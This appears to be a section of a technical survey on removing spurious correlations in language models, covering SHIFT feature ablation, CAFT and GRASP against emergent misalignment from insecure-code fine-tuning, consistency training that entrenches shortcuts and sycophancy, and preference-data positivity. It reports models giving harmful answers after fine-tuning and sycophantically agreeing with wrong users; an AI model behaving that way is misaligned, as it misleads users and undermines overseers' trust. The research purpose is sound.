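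### Reading the features and removing some

To change this without new labels, Marks and colleagues needed units of the network that a person can interpret. Single neurons rarely qualify, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of directions, only a few of which are active at once:

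$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x).$$

The fixed directions $v_i$ are called features, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of each feature in the input $x$, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the other terms leave out. Training penalizes this error and the total strength of the features, and the second penalty keeps most strengths at zero. These autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the activations had coordinates.

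The procedure, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss on the ambiguous biographies would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with a large effect. There were 67.
2. Have a person interpret each feature from the passages of general text that activate it most and the words whose probabilities change most without it. The person then decides whether it is relevant to the task.
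3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same ambiguous biographies.

Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant. One of those 55 responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they removed it. They kept a feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse".

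All figures in the table are percentages on the balanced test set.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
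| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT matched the profession accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data and came within three points of its worst-group accuracy. By the calculation above, accuracy in the two missing groups rose from 24.5% to 91.1%. Retraining used the same labels that had originally produced a gender classifier, but it did no harm this time, presumably because little gender information was left in the activations.

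The missing information came from the 55 judgements. Someone who wanted a gender classifier could have taken the same 67 features and made the opposite choices. DivDis and D-BAT get this information from a few labelled examples, but SHIFT uses no biographies from the missing groups. The concept bottleneck also depends on human judgement. Its classifier's only inputs are a biography's similarities to each of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", so a person has to decide in advance what is relevant.

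Human judgement was as good as labels for choosing features. When Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to find the 55 features most responsible for gender accuracy, removing those features gave the same profession accuracy of 88.5%. (The worst-group figure of 62.9% in that row must be wrong if the groups were equal in size, because the two averages imply that no group was below 68%.)

This is strong evidence for one pair of professions and an attribute that obvious words in the text reveal. The result does not seem limited to Pythia-70M. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) ran the same task on three language models. Its faster method, CircuitLasso, had about the same profession accuracy as SHIFT, and gender accuracy was again near 50%.

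### Features that mix both concepts

SHIFT either removes a feature entirely or keeps all of it, so it can't remove only the gender signal from a feature that carries both profession and gender. Suppose a positive score means "nurse". Let $p$ be 1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor, and $g$ be 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. One feature contributes $p$, another $2g$, and a third, which responds to phrases typical of female nurses, contributes $p+3g$. The total is $2p+5g$, so a male nurse scores −3 and the classifier labels him a professor. Removing the pure gender feature raises his score only to −1. Removing the mixed feature as well gives the right answer, but also removes half of the profession signal.

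Neurons are an extreme case of such mixing. Machine learning researchers rated the interpretability of the most influential features in the profession task at 81.5 out of 100 on average, against 36.0 for neurons. Marks and colleagues could interpret essentially none of the neurons and gave up on a neuron version of SHIFT. Even when they used balanced labels to choose 55 neurons to remove, gender accuracy stayed at 73.2%, so knowing which concept is unwanted is not enough if the available units don't separate it from the wanted one.

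The autoencoders also miss part of each activation. This remainder, $\varepsilon(x)$, accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance, and nobody can inspect it for gender. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialized for rare concepts, which recovered some features the general ones had missed. Running SHIFT with them increased profession accuracy by 1.7%.

### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

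SHIFT repairs a classifier on top of a fixed language model. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and others introduced in 2025, intervenes while the language model itself is learning. It starts from a direction in the model's activations that someone has labelled as the unwanted concept. One version gets its directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, and another gets them from a sparse autoencoder. If $v$ is such a direction, with length 1, ablation replaces each activation $h$ during training with

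$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

Fine-tuning then can't use that direction to reduce the loss, so it has to fit the data some other way. As in SHIFT, a judgement about a concept replaces the missing examples.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, compared CAFT's published results with their own on a dataset of insecure code. A language model had written the code after being told to hide the flaws as a malicious programmer would, so every example combines the task, writing insecure code, with a malicious persona. Models fine-tuned on this dataset also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and others had earlier found that this broad misalignment did not appear when the same insecure code was presented as educational, which amounts to adding one of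 the missing groups, insecure code without a malicious persona.

The table gives results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, it wrote vulnerable code on 39.9% of the test prompts.

| Training method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Vulnerable code on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
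| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The middle column leaves out incoherent answers; with them included, ordinary fine-tuning produced 59.1% misaligned answers. CAFT with principal components prevented most of the misalignment but lost about a sixth of the task performance that fine-tuning had added. The autoencoder version kept more of the added performance but prevented less than half of the misalignment.

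Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that a pretrained model may have legitimate uses for the direction that CAFT deletes. Their alternative, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way. For each weight matrix, it finds the dominant pattern in the total change, given by the top singular vectors $u$ and $v$ of the update. It then discards that model and fine-tunes again from the start, subtracting the same pattern from every gradient $G$:

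$$G\;\leftarrow\;G-\langle G,\,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top.$$

The model keeps whatever pretraining had stored along this direction, but fine-tuning can hardly add to it.

Nobody labels a concept in GRASP, so it has to get the missing information from pretraining and from assumptions about the gradients. The persona must push the weights in the same direction in every example. The task must be varied, as insecure code is, so that its gradients spread over many directions. And the persona must be much more surprising to the pretrained model than the task is, which makes its gradients larger. Under these assumptions, and with enough examples, the recovered directions satisfy

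$$|u^\top u_S|\cdot|v^\top v_S|\;\ge\;1-\frac{2\lVert\mu_T\rVert}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r}}.$$

Here $u_S$ and $v_S$ are the persona's true directions, $\bar\alpha$ is the average size of its gradient, $\mu_T$ is the average task gradient, and $r$ is roughly the number of directions over which the task gradient spreads. A left-hand side of 1 means perfect recovery. If the task gradient is a quarter as large as the persona's and spreads over 25 directions, the left-hand side is at least 0.9.

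These assumptions would be doubtful for the professors and nurses. General text already associates nurses with women, so a pretrained model would not assign a very low probability to female nurses, and the bound might then guarantee nothing. Pretraining can help a model separate two concepts only if the model learned during pretraining that they are distinct.

Even a direction derived from correctly labelled answers may not keep misalignment low. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tried their gradient method with such a direction, misalignment was 0.6% after one pass through the data but 3.3% after two, apparently because the model learned other directions for the persona.

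In a test with bad medical advice and a smaller model, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%. A CAFT-style method using GRASP's directions reduced them only to 1.3%, but scored higher on the training task, with 2.85 out of 5 compared with GRASP's 2.28.

### Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied what happens when a model that has learned a shortcut then learns from its own answers. For one dataset, they kept only positive restaurant reviews that mention ambiance and negative ones that do not. They used 2,019 of the resulting 4,038 reviews in the first training phase. Open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters learned to rate each review's sentiment from 0 to 4. Africa and Mani tested the models on 4,279 counterexamples, which were positive reviews that do not mention ambiance and negative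 ones that do.

After the first phase, the models followed the shortcut on an average of 40.3% of these counterexamples. A model that had learned only the ambiance rule would have followed it on all of them, and the labels gave no reason to prefer sentiment. Pretraining probably explains the lower rate, because it had already given the models a good deal of information about what an angry review looks like. The 40.3% is only a rough measure of the shortcut, because it can include ordinary misreadings and because Africa and Mani excluded runs in which the first phase failed to produce the fault.

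The second training phase was consistency training, which rewards a model when its outputs agree with each other. Africa and Mani tried seven versions. The table shows the average change in the shortcut rate for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

| Version | Source of the training signal | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The most probable of three answers | +2.2 |
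| Diverse decoding | The best of three answers, according to a separate ranking model | −3.9 |
| Multi-view | Answers that agree across formats | +2.5 |
| Self-refinement | The model's revision of its own draft | +0.1 |
| Self-rewarding | An answer with the model's own score attached | −2.7 |
| Activation consistency | Similar activations with and without a biasing cue | +9.5 |
| Bias-augmented consistency | Similar outputs with and without a biasing cue | −13.2 |

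The first five versions reduced the shortcut in 57 of 123 runs, which is close to chance. That is plausible when the correlation is complete, because a model's agreement with itself cannot show whether ambiance or sentiment is the right basis for its answers. If the second phase used the other half of the filtered reviews, as seems likely from the numbers, both rules would also have given the same rating on every review. Even with counterexamples, a model that followed the shortcut would have used its own mistakes as training labels.

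The last two versions do use outside information, because someone has to choose which cue should make no difference. But their average effects went in opposite directions, and neither was statistically significant.

In models with 70 billion parameters, the shortcut became weaker in 9 of 10 runs, by 25.5 points on average. Larger models may have better sentiment knowledge from pretraining to use instead of the shortcut, but Africa and Mani trained these models with only one random seed and treat the result as exploratory.

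Another of their datasets had a similar gap but a worse outcome. It contained about 20 problems in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The user is always right and the assistant always confirms the answer, so a model could fit the data either by checking the answer or by simply agreeing with the user. When the user was wrong in the test, the models agreed 77.6% of the time on average. Consistency training reduced this sycophancy in only 43 of 174 runs.

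Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces agreement because agreement is a more stable behaviour than, for example, exploiting flaws in a test. The effect also depended on earlier training. Consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B, but changed it by an average of only −0.2 points in the version already tuned to follow instructions. Selecting answers seems to have contributed too, since training on a single unselected answer per prompt did not increase sycophancy on average.

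### Preference data for reward models

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) states the positivity condition for such data. If the condition applied to exact wording, every prompt and every pair of responses would need a chance of appearing, which no dataset can satisfy in practice. The paper replaces it with latent positivity, which requires only that every combination of the relevant features can occur. These features might include the topic, the tone and whether the response is correct. If they capture everything that affects people's preferences, a reward model can score a new text based on others with the same features.

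The well-known HH-RLHF dataset violates the positivity condition across its two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. Labellers judged helpfulness on responses to ordinary requests, and harmlessness on responses to prompts meant to elicit harm. Nobody judged the first kind of response for harmlessness or the second for helpfulness, so two of the four combinations of prompt type and objective are empty.

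Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested three reward models on the missing combinations, using a version of the dataset with synthetic labels. All three received the objective as an input. One was a standard network, another had a separate output for each objective, and the last also had a penalty that discouraged its representation from revealing the objective. When the training data lacked these combinations, all three models scored just below 55% on them, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose when the training data included some of the combinations, and the penalty then helped considerably.

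In a separate experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed how much a near-violation can matter. They used a dataset with scores for truthfulness, $z_1$, and instruction following, $z_2$, and defined the true reward as $\tfrac14z_1+\tfrac34z_2$. If the two scores were always equal, any weights that add up to 1 would fit the data, as with the face and the moustache. But if response A is 2 points more truthful than response B to the same prompt and 1 point worse at following instructions, A's reward is 0.25 lower than B's under the true weights and 1.25 higher under the reversed weights, $\tfrac34z_1+\tfrac14z_2$.

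They then varied the correlation between the two scores but kept it partial, and tested on pairs in which the scores were negatively correlated. Accuracy fell from 64.5% with no training correlation to 59.7% with a correlation of 0.6 and 57.8% with 0.9. On new data like the training set, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so ordinary preference data can be correlated enough to reduce accuracy in this way. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting data in which researchers deliberately vary such features.

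Marks and colleagues mention a harder case, in which a supervisor's approval and genuinely desirable behaviour predict the reward equally well. Varying the features would be enough only if someone could tell when the supervisor had approved of undesirable behaviour.

### Attributes nobody thinks to look for

CAFT requires someone to identify the unwanted concept. SHIFT only requires them to recognise a feature as irrelevant when they see it. But the autoencoder must have a feature for the attribute, that feature must have a large enough effect to be among those the person reviews, and its irrelevance must be apparent. If all the professors' biographies came from one website and all the nurses' from another, a feature for the first site's punctuation might be hard to recognise.

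*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) widens the search for spurious attributes by having a language model propose superficial patterns in training texts, each written as a small program that returns true or false. Statistical tests then select the patterns associated with a label, which in MultiNLI included the familiar negation cue. Further tests checked whether trained classifiers relied on each pattern, and confirmed this for 9 of 10 patterns in one classifier and 6 in another. The search also found interpretable spurious correlations in RewardBench2, a preference dataset.

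Complete correlation would interfere with this process at several points. An optional filter discards patterns that cover nearly all examples of a label, because they may be part of the label's definition. "Mentions ambiance" covers every positive review in Africa and Mani's training set, so the filter could discard this spurious pattern. The first test of reliance uses examples in which the pattern appears with the wrong label, and there are none. The final repair, last-layer refitting, needs examples from every group, but at least one group is empty.

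The step after the first test could still work. A language model edits the pattern out of a text while keeping the meaning relevant to the label, and Ravuru and Srivastava check whether the classifier's prediction changes. For the restaurant reviews, they would delete the remark about ambiance from a positive review and see whether the predicted rating falls. A fall would show that the classifier relies on the remark, but a person would still have to decide whether praise for ambiance is a legitimate reason for a higher rating.
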